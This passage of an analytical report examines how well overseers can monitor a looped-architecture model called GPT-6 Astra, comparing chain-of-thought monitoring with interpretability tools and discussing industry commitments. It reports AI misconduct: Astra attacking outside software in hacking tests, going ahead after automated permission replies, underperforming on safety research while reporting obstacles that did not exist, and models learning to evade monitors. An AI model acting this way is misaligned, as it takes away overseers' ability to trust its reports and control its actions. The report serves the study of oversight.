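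AISI had limited time for testing, and it warned that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Competition maths may also suit silent reasoning better than most work does. A model that can do half an hour of maths in one pass can't necessarily plan half an hour of sabotage, which would involve looking things up and reacting to what it finds. Even so, this result weakens Pachocki's reassurance more than any other. Hashim had reasonably inferred from the factor of two that Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning. Astra's depth limits how many steps it can take before it writes something, but how much it gets done in those steps depends on its training, and that amount grew a lot in one generation.

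### Is the better behaviour real?

A model that breaks fewer rules needs less monitoring, and OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it decided to release Astra. The company described alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. But some of the evidence for better alignment comes from reading the chain of thought.

This affects some results in the table more than others. The planted systems give the firmest evidence, because OpenAI checked whether the model attacked them, and a model can't lower that figure by writing less. In the replayed coding tasks, a monitor used the chain of thought to help judge misconduct. If Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating material, part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may be due to misconduct that the monitor missed.

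Tests are also less informative if the model knows it is being tested. In the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this excluded only tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo had only three days to test and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

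Mowshowitz went further in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, arguing that a perfect score on the planted systems was worse news than a moderate improvement. Earlier models had cheated even when they were sure to be caught, which let people see the problem, but a model that suddenly stops may have learned to recognise the trap. One critic objected that Mowshowitz would have treated any result as bad news. He replied that he would have welcomed a fall in cheating of up to about 50% to 75%, and that "almost never" was what frightened him. It is hard to see why a larger fall should be bad news, especially since OpenAI had trained Astra against cheating on other tasks and would have hoped for this result.

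AISI's findings don't fit his explanation neatly. It put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. So Astra did not behave well every time it had reason to suspect a test. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and AISI could not yet tell whether it attacked because it believed the targets were fake.

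Astra's chain of thought was still informative in these runs, since it revealed reasoning that a log of its actions would not have. In a subset that AISI examined, the model always considered what was in scope before it acted, and in some cases it recognised that the replies to its requests for permission were automated and went ahead anyway.

### How much did the architecture matter?

Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed its pretraining data, its grading during reinforcement learning and its safety training, along with whatever it did to the architecture. Any of these could have affected what the model writes.

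OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the difference in controllability. It is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened in the same way with earlier models. This points towards training as the cause, as does the earlier rise in the score from 1.7% to 16.1% between GPT-5.5 and Sol. However, OpenAI did not describe the comparison behind its conclusion, and it was still investigating the cause.

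Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was claiming that recurrent depth explained little or none of the loss of monitorability, and he doubted it. The statement in the system card is narrower and covers only controllability. OpenAI attributes most of the fall in monitorability to shorter chains of thought, which one would expect from a model that can do more computation before each word. Its later study of the whole training process also found that some architectural changes improve how well a model performs without a chain of thought.

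The size of the change doesn't show whether the extra depth caused it. If the length of problem a model can solve silently grew in proportion to its depth, doubling the depth would raise Sol's 3.6 minutes to about 7, and something else would have to explain the rest of the rise to 30.9. But with some methods, a little extra depth helps much more. In the pointer example, each additional round doubled the number of links the model could follow, so three more rounds multiplied that number by eight. Nobody knows which case is closer to competition maths. Better pretraining could also have produced the whole gain, and a length penalty could have produced the shorter chains.

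Most likely, training caused most of the rise in controllability, and extra depth contributed an unknown amount to the shorter chains. To measure that contribution, OpenAI would have to train three models on the same data with the same rewards: one with 120 layers, one that runs its 120 layers twice, and one with 240 different layers. If all three wrote similarly informative chains of thought, that would largely rule out the architecture as a cause. If both deeper models wrote less than the first, depth would be the cause, and Pachocki would be right that loops are no worse than layers. If the looped model did worse than the one with 240 layers, his argument would fail.

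The deeper models would probably be more capable, and more capable models may write less because the problems are easier for them. The researchers would therefore have to compare the models on problems they solve equally often. They would also need to test each model before and after reinforcement learning, in case depth matters only because that training can make use of it.

Training three models of Astra's size would be very expensive, but smaller ones at several sizes might reveal the pattern. A cheaper option would be to train one model with a varying number of loops, as Geiping and colleagues did, then change the number of loops and see how its written reasoning changes. This would measure the effect of depth while holding the weights and training data constant, but it wouldn't separate the effect of loops from that of ordinary layers.

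For Astra, only OpenAI has the models and records that such work would need. In *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, the nonprofit Redwood Research asks companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and to report externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their designs allow. It suggests measuring this by opaque serial depth. If OpenAI published that figure for GPT-4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, outsiders could at least check the factor of two.

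## Could interpretability tools make unwritten reasoning acceptable?

Opaque serial depth counts everything a model does between written tokens as unreadable. Interpretability researchers are trying to make this computation readable by building tools that turn a network's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, into something people can use. If those tools became good enough, a developer could let a model reason in whatever form worked best.

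### Ranking architectures by what tools can read

During the dispute over Astra, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that efforts to interpret chains of thought were bound to prove too fragile. In a post reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, he called them "an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety". He thought the effort to preserve chains of thought had been worthwhile, but he rejected the principle that they must stay legible. He argued that work on making models legible should "go far beyond chain of thought fidelity".

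Achiam didn't name a replacement, but a colleague who posts as roon proposed mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts carry out its computation. Stressing that this was not OpenAI's position, roon said that developers have to preserve monitorability by whatever means and that interpretability is the lasting solution. roon predicted that within a year it would produce monitors at least as good as those that read chains of thought.

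If this is right, people should rank architectures by how well they can read them with the available tools. A looped model that engineers can inspect at every loop might then rank above an ordinary model whose fluent text omits important parts of its reasoning. Muehlhauser made a related point in 2013, suspecting that some of a method's transparency comes from a good interface for inspecting it.

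Text does leave things out, as the experiments with planted hints showed, and Astra is a more worrying example. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that when the model worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. On otherwise matched coding tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when the description was capabilities research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag misalignment. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. A tool that could read its activations might help to determine whether it was.

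### Probes

The simplest such tool is the probe, which OpenAI already uses as a first filter on some of its traffic. A probe takes an activation *h* and returns a score between 0 and 1:

> score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for the bank's loan model, an auditor could run several thousand applications twice, changing only the address, and label the cases where the decision changed. The auditor would then adjust *w* and *b* until the score separated those cases from the rest. Running the finished probe takes little more than one multiplication per number in the vector, so it can check far more activity than a second language model could.

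Ferreira and colleagues cite several encouraging results. Chan and colleagues predicted misaligned behaviour more reliably from activations than from the reasoning text. Mirtaheri and Belkin could detect that a hint had changed a model's answer even when the chain of thought didn't mention the hint. Ramjee tested a latent reasoning model, similar to Coconut, that contained a planted backdoor. A probe on its latent steps detected misaligned reasoning when the output looked fine.

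But a probe tests only for what its builder chose, and the builder needs labelled examples of the misconduct. It can also learn the wrong feature, like the network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather. If most of the auditor's labelled rejections came from one city, the probe might learn to recognise that city.

### Turning an activation into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to read activations without choosing a question first. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two more copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser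 for descriptions that lead to a close match, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. The researchers measure the match as

> variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation and *h̄* is the average of all activations. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both copies first practised on summaries written by another Claude model, which usually brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

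A high score doesn't prove that a description is true, because the training rewards only reconstruction. The researchers therefore looked for independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. The descriptions led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

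In another test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced references to rabbits in the description with references to mice, converted the original and edited versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then usually stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often wrote "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time.

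The most important results for oversight concern a model's awareness that it is being tested, which developers have mostly been able to detect only when the model writes it down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations showed this awareness in 16% of coding runs where the model could take destructive actions, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations.

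Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the tool by changing conditions that ought to affect that belief. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the measured awareness rose or fell respectively. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise. This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to suspicion, but the researchers don't claim that a figure of 26% means the model suspected a test 26% of the time.

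The percentages also depend on how the team counted. They described 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any one of the descriptions referred to a test. If signs of suspicion appear at one token in 200, this procedure will find them in only

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

of transcripts. If one description in 1,000 mentions a test by mistake, the procedure will wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

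In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Its suspicion that it was being tested appeared more often in its text than in the interpretability tool's descriptions. Sampling explains part of the gap, since the remark takes up only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long and a sample of tokens can miss it. But when the researchers looked at tokens right next to the remark, those descriptions did not mention the suspicion either.

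Anthropic also gave the tool to AI auditors, which had to find a hidden motive trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. When auditors had no access to the model's training data, they succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, compared with less than 3% without it. When the tool was trained on a later layer of the model, its output included some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them, so an auditor using that version could have missed the motive.

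The descriptions also contain invented details. One quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the input contained no such line. People can catch mistakes like this by reading the transcript, but they can't check claims about the model's thoughts that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. Recurring claims are more often correct, at least when they are about the input.

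Using the verbaliser on whole transcripts would also take a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. The Hugging Face agents produced many transcripts of more than a million tokens, and each would need at least half a billion. For now, the tool is suited to closely examining passages that a person or another tool has already selected.

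### The same monitors on written and latent reasoning

In August 2026 Ferreira and colleagues directly tested whether overseers lose anything when a model stops writing out its reasoning, which the experiments above don't show. They compared monitors on versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that reasoned in words, reasoned in vectors or answered immediately. The vector versions used the latent methods CODI and SIM-CoT, and the tasks were maths problems and common-sense questions.

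A user's remark in the prompt suggested the correct answer, and the monitor had to tell whether the remark had changed the model's answer. The researchers used correct hints because wrong ones would have made the task too easy. A model that repeats a wrong answer from the prompt almost certainly got it there, but it might have worked out a correct answer by itself. The original latent models didn't reliably follow hints, and on maths the hint lowered their scores, so the researchers trained all the models to use hints.

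The table gives each monitor's AUROC, which is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen hint-driven answer above a randomly chosen answer that isn't hint-driven. Guessing would give 0.5. The scores on familiar questions are calculated from the published scores on new datasets and the average changes, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Model and monitor | Maths | Maths, new dataset | Common sense | Common sense, new dataset |
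|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in words, monitor reads the text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Reasons in words, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, monitor reads translated vectors | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, monitor reads translated vectors | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Answers at once, probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

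On familiar maths problems, latent reasoning was almost as easy to monitor as text. The text was useful there because a hint that changed the model's answer usually left a visible contradiction. The answer differed from the last written calculation in 79% of these cases, compared with 4% otherwise. On common-sense questions, the model could write a plausible case for whatever the user suggested, and the text monitor did much worse.

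The translations in the table come from the logit lens, which applies the model's own word-choosing step to an internal vector to find the words closest to it. This often produced numbers from the calculation on maths problems, but mostly unreadable fragments on common-sense questions. SIM-CoT's decoder, which had learned to reconstruct written steps, turned every vector on the common-sense questions into the same uninformative phrase beginning with "People".

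Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words. Their experiment supports that conclusion, but it is weak evidence for giving up written reasoning. The probes in the table read the activations at the answer, not the latent reasoning that led to it, and they did at least as well on the model that didn't reason at all. The probes may have detected a difference between copying an answer and producing one, which wouldn't help an overseer follow a long plan.

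A probe can also fail on new datasets. The score of SIM-CoT's probe fell from 0.78 on the first dataset to 0.53 on common-sense questions, little better than guessing. The probe on the model that reasoned in words lost much less. An overseer who had validated SIM-CoT's probe on the first dataset would have had no warning of the drop.

The study also covered only one small base model, one kind of hint, and behaviour that the researchers had deliberately trained into the model. It did not include looped models. Copying a hint takes almost no reasoning, so we can't infer from the results whether a probe would detect misconduct that a leading model planned over thousands of latent steps.

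### Networks built to be understood

Probes and descriptions are ways to read a network that nobody designed to be readable. A developer could instead design the network to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In an ordinary transformer, most units in one layer connect to most units in the next. The researchers forced the great majority of the connection weights to be zero during training, which left each unit with only a few connections.

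They then gave the models simple tasks in Python code and removed every part that a task did not need. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to follow by hand. Two units in an early layer detect that a quotation mark is present and whether it is single or double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching one. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

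This comes closer than a chain of thought to what Yudkowsky wanted, because it explains the mechanism itself and so covers cases nobody has tried. But it explains only how a small model matches quotation marks, and much of the rest of that model remained unexplained. The researchers also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while the largest Gemma 3 model has about 27 billion weights.

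Sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model costs $10 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost at least $1 billion. Favoring architectures that tools can read more easily therefore carries its own version of the monitorability tax, which in this example is far higher than any estimate for avoiding loops. The researchers had some early success in linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model. If that works at scale, developers might get some of the benefit without running the sparse model in production.

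### What tools add when a model also writes

All of these tools also work on models that reason in words. A developer who keeps the text can therefore use both. Suppose that a text monitor catches 70% of misconduct and a probe catches 70%. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

A developer who then switched to latent reasoning would need a probe that caught 91% by itself to be no worse off. In practice, the two monitors may miss some of the same cases, which would reduce the benefit of having both, and using two also produces more false alarms. Still, people who hold the rival view have to show that latent reasoning makes the tools better, or that text adds almost nothing to them. In the study of latent reasoning, probes did not work consistently better on the latent models.

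Anthropic has also reported a case in which interpretability tools did not help AI predictors judge whether a change to the conditions would alter a model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also examine the model's activations up to five times with one of three tools, each chosen because it had helped in earlier auditing games. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor. A latent reasoning model would give predictors less text to read, and nobody knows whether the tools would make up the difference.

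Written reasoning also helps researchers notice when a tool is wrong. In the blackmail test, they knew the descriptions had missed some of the model's suspicion only because the model had written it down. With a latent model, they might have found the low reading reassuring.

It isn't clear that a tool like Anthropic's would work as well on such a model either. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say some of a model's information might be impossible to put into words. Alex Mallen, whose reaction to Astra appears in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expected models that reason privately for long periods to learn concepts people don't understand. If so, the descriptions would become less reliable as overseers came to depend on them more.

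Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability" and dismissed the idea that interpretability had made it unnecessary. He has no professional reason to play down interpretability tools.

### Text is hard to check too

Someone who prefers interpretability tools can answer that written reasoning has the same problem, because outside staged tests nobody knows what a chain of thought has left out. On seven of Anthropic's evaluations, the descriptions showed test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, but the model never mentioned it in writing. Either the tool was wrong or the text was incomplete, and the evidence from the changed prompts makes the second more likely. Activations also have an advantage because they must contain whatever determined the answer, which a chain of thought can omit, but extracting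 it is difficult.

The essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* applies this standard both to interpretability and to judging a model from outside, and argues that their flaws are equally serious. Even the best interpretability tools make errors, and networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, which makes the concepts hard to separate. The essay doesn't expect either approach to justify high confidence that a model isn't deceptive.

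Training can undermine both as well. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which models learned to evade monitors that read their activations, much as other models learned to hide cheating from monitors that read their text. In some early runs without the practice on summaries, the verbaliser's descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. A private code that only the reconstructor could decode would have scored as well as English. The finished versions passed a check for this, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score.

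Interpretability tools and written reasoning have similar kinds of problems, but researchers know much more about how written reasoning performs. When Achiam called chain-of-thought monitoring "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety", Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a whole literature measures how far people can rely on it. Those measurements cover leading models and tasks that require long reasoning, where the depth argument gives a reason to expect informative text. Interpretability tools have no comparable record on long latent reasoning. But the measurements of written reasoning also show monitorability falling from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, which supports Achiam's forecast that the text won't last. Shavit replied that an eventual failure is no reason to break something useful before a replacement exists.

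roon's prediction could also come true without making anyone safer. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that strong interpretability tools would be working within a year, and pointed out that they might overtake chain-of-thought monitoring simply because chains of thought had become useless. A fair test would compare new tools with what text monitors achieved on a model such as Sol, using the same kinds of misconduct. Charles Foster, another participant in the exchange, put the burden on those who want to rely on a model's internals. They would have to develop the methods, prove that they work and make them cheap enough to use at scale.

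## Should developers commit to legible architectures, and could a commitment hold?

Until someone shows that a tool can read activations as reliably as a monitor reads text, developers who want to oversee a model's reasoning have to keep that reasoning in text, which has disadvantages. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues used the term "monitorability tax" for one of them. Training against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach a model to hide its cheating, so they suggested that developers may have to forgo strong training of this kind, even though a little of it had made the agents they tested more capable and better behaved. The term now also covers extra computing, slower answers and capable designs that a developer turns down.

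### The price of longer reasoning

Developers can pay part of the tax in computing. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's earlier research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computation. With made-up prices, the comparison might look like this:

| | Larger model, short reasoning | Smaller model, long reasoning |
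|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens | $10 | $4 |
| Tokens per task | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per task | 2.0 cents | 3.2 cents |
| Tokens per second | 50 | 100 |
| Time per task | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |

The developer pays 1.2 cents more per task, an increase of 60%, and the user waits twice as long. For a service that handles 10 million tasks a day, the extra cost is about $44 million a year. The developer could pay much less by using the smaller model only where misconduct would do the most damage. If 5% of tasks give the model access to sensitive systems, using the smaller model only for those tasks would raise the total bill by 3%.

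Whether that cost is worth paying depends on what the extra monitoring prevents. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to analyse the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. The same money would pay for longer reasoning on about 33 million tasks. If longer reasoning prevented one such attack in that many tasks, the money saved on analysis would cover its cost, even without counting the damage from the attack.

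This option won't always exist, because on the hardest tasks there may be no smaller model that can match a larger one by writing more. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a group of volunteers considered training small models to reason at greater length, but concluded that the approach had serious limits. They turned instead to a design that adapts how much computation it uses, and that is trained to move reasoning into text where possible. Their results are still preliminary.

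Avoiding looped layers involves a different tradeoff. A developer could replace 100 layers run twice with 200 separate layers, but this would take more memory, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, and would leave the opaque serial depth about the same. To keep more of the reasoning in text, the developer has to run 100 layers only once and accept either a weaker model or longer chains of thought.

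### What people have asked developers to do

The least demanding proposal is to measure monitorability and publish the results, as Korbak and colleagues asked in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, made the same request in its *Issue Brief* of January 2026, which calls for standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful a chain of thought is, with the scores in model cards "as appropriate". OpenAI has published scores for Astra and released its monitorability tests for others to use. Nobody can compare models without such figures, but publishing a bad score doesn't oblige a company to act on it.

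The Forum also wants developers to use the scores when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. For instance, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. OpenAI accepts the principle and calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the principle affects decisions. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* said that OpenAI seemed to have no plan to fix this, but accepted that monitors could still catch certain attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both reasoning and actions. OpenAI may have considered the decline in monitorability and judged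 that those monitors were good enough. Without a minimum score announced in advance, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

A cap on opaque serial depth would set such a limit for the architecture. Redwood Research has asked companies to report externally verified figures, and a cap would add a number they agree not to exceed. Suppose the cap were 34,000, twice the upper bound of 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues gave for the open reasoning models they examined. A developer could run all the layers of a model with GPT-3's depth of about 8,100 four times per token (32,400) and stay below the cap, but feeding the model's vectors back for five steps in a row (40,500) would exceed it. Sharing a cache between loops would also exceed it if the sharing let unreadable computation grow with every token. The cap would treat a loop and a new layer alike, which would answer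 Alexander's objection to singling out loops.

Others want a voluntary norm against latent recurrence that doesn't specify a number. While working at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni, a lead author on the 2025 position paper, publicly backed a proposal to avoid neuralese. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, he called it "among the top things we should do as an industry" to lower the risk that AI kills everyone, though he didn't think it was enough. The Frontier Model Forum's version is weaker. It prefers, "all else equal", architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight. Other things are rarely equal in a competitive market, and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

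A norm like this also has to define "latent recurrence". If the term covers any repeated layer, Astra apparently already violates the norm, while an ordinary model of the same depth does not. If it covers only reasoning that can continue indefinitely without text, Astra may comply. A cap on depth is one way to set the limit.

### Limits on capability instead of architecture

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he thought AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring improves.

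Pachocki would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, and on other measurements. He expects major new capabilities, and further damage to current forms of auditing, when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that companies split text into tokens differently, with Anthropic using many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

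For example, suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that −log *p* adds up to 910 for both. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,820, then

> 910 / 1,300 = 0.70 and 910 / 1,820 = 0.50

The second model appears to be far over the limit, even though it predicts the text no better. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had been trained on.

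A more serious problem for legibility is that a perplexity limit might encourage the designs that critics of Astra want to prevent, unless the "other measurements" include depth or monitorability. Looped models can match or beat ordinary ones at reasoning while predicting text slightly worse, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its model's reasoning by adding loops.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, in an essay published on 30 November. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they didn't say where that threshold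 should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own essay a few hours earlier, asking for a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Diario TI reports that he welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, according to Business Standard.

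Press accounts of the two essays mention no rule about recurrence or other architectural features. A law like the one Amodei wants could still cover these features if the agency had the power to refuse models that nobody could monitor. The existing rules that Business Standard describes, in the European Union, California and New York, require developers to assess risks, publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents, but none of these duties limits how a model reasons.

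The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a more ambitious scheme called *Plan A*, in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. Under its rule of "total research transparency", anyone could see almost everything any AI researcher can see, including architecture designs and training code. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the parties would then discuss whatever worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. *Plan A* is the only one of these schemes in which governments could inspect a new kind of recurrence before a company built a product on it, but it is also the furthest from anything that exists.

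### Where the other developers stand

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have supported legible reasoning mainly through the position paper that some of their researchers signed and through the Frontier Model Forum's brief. Neither document commits either company to avoiding loops or latent feedback.

xAI and the large Chinese developers don't appear to have taken a public position on recurrence. ByteDance's researchers have helped to advance the technique through their work on Ouro. That doesn't show what ByteDance would do with a leading product, but a norm among American companies alone would leave out some of the people who know most about training these models.

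Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like the body that regulates American stockbrokers. The new body could set a shared depth limit or a minimum monitorability score. But by the time of the test, a developer would already have chosen the architecture and paid for the training run, so abandoning the model would be most expensive then.

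### Why a company might break its promise

An opinion piece in Mint, published the week after Astra's launch, described less readable reasoning as a commercial advantage and accused Altman of starting a more dangerous race to exploit it. Whether a commitment to legible architectures could hold in such a race depends on how much the advantage is worth.

In an example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, each earn 10 if both keep reasoning in text. If only one adopts latent reasoning, it takes business worth 4 from the other. Each adoption also costs each developer 3, because an accident with either model would bring lawsuits, lost customers or harsh regulation for the whole industry.

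| | B keeps written reasoning | B adopts latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps written reasoning** | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 11 |
| **A adopts latent reasoning** | A 11, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

A does better by switching whether B keeps written reasoning (11 instead of 10) or switches too (4 instead of 3). B faces the same choice, so both switch and earn 4, although both would have earned 10 by keeping written reasoning. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each company gains by breaking it whatever the other does.

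A penalty could. Breaking the promise gains 1 point, so the expected penalty has to be larger than that:

> chance of detection × penalty > 1

The penalty has to exceed 4 points if outsiders have a one-in-four chance of noticing, but a little over 1 point is enough if the chance is nine in ten.

Suppose the company that switches alone gains only 2, while the other still loses 4, perhaps because some of the lost customers go to a third company. Switching first then earns 9 instead of 10, so neither company has a reason to start. But if one switches, the other still does better by following. A promise not to switch can therefore hold without any penalty for breaking it, provided each company can see that the other is keeping it. However, a false rumour that one has switched could start the race, as Pachocki and Mowshowitz feared.

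OpenAI's public complaints fit the second version better. It says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September had a "real competitive cost". If OpenAI expected to gain from racing no matter what its rivals did, knowing their standards wouldn't affect its choice. But a company that intended to race anyway could say the same things.

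The most important unknown is how much latent reasoning improves performance. If Alexander's figure from Claude Fable is roughly right and loops add very little, companies could give them up with little loss, and a norm might hold. If researchers learn to train models that reason in vectors for thousands of steps, the gain could be far larger, and a company might accept almost any penalty to get it. Developers would therefore find it easier to agree on a limit now than after one of them has built a product that depends on exceeding it.

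The table also leaves out everyone who isn't a developer. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation that led to the attack on its systems. Two companies could rationally agree to accept a risk that falls mostly on other people, and a commitment between them would not prevent this. That is a reason to prefer law to a private agreement, even one that would hold.

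### What an outsider could check

A promise about architecture is easier to verify than a promise to be careful, because it concerns a definite fact, such as whether a model runs its layers four times per token. However, outsiders can learn only as much as the company's level of access allows.

| What to check | Who could do it | What the check might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and loops in an open-weight model | Anyone who can read the code | Changes by people who retrain it or run it differently |
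| Layers and loops in a closed model | An assessor with the source code and the model in use | Hidden paths through a shared cache, unless the assessor also sees the software that runs the model |
| Monitorability scores | An assessor with the raw chains of thought | Misconduct unlike the tests, or training that improves only the test scores |
| Ability without written reasoning | Someone who can switch reasoning off | Skills the model has but does not show in the test |

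Customers can't count the loops in a closed model, and timing its tokens wouldn't reveal the number, since a slow model might just have more layers or slower hardware. Someone inside the company could calculate the opaque serial depth from the code and publish only the total. Others could then check the total against the cap without learning how the developer arranged the model's layers, though competitors would still learn something from it. OpenAI accepted a similar drawback when it published its perplexity figures, and Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But outsiders can't verify those figures, which come from OpenAI's internal code, and they couldn't verify a published depth total either.

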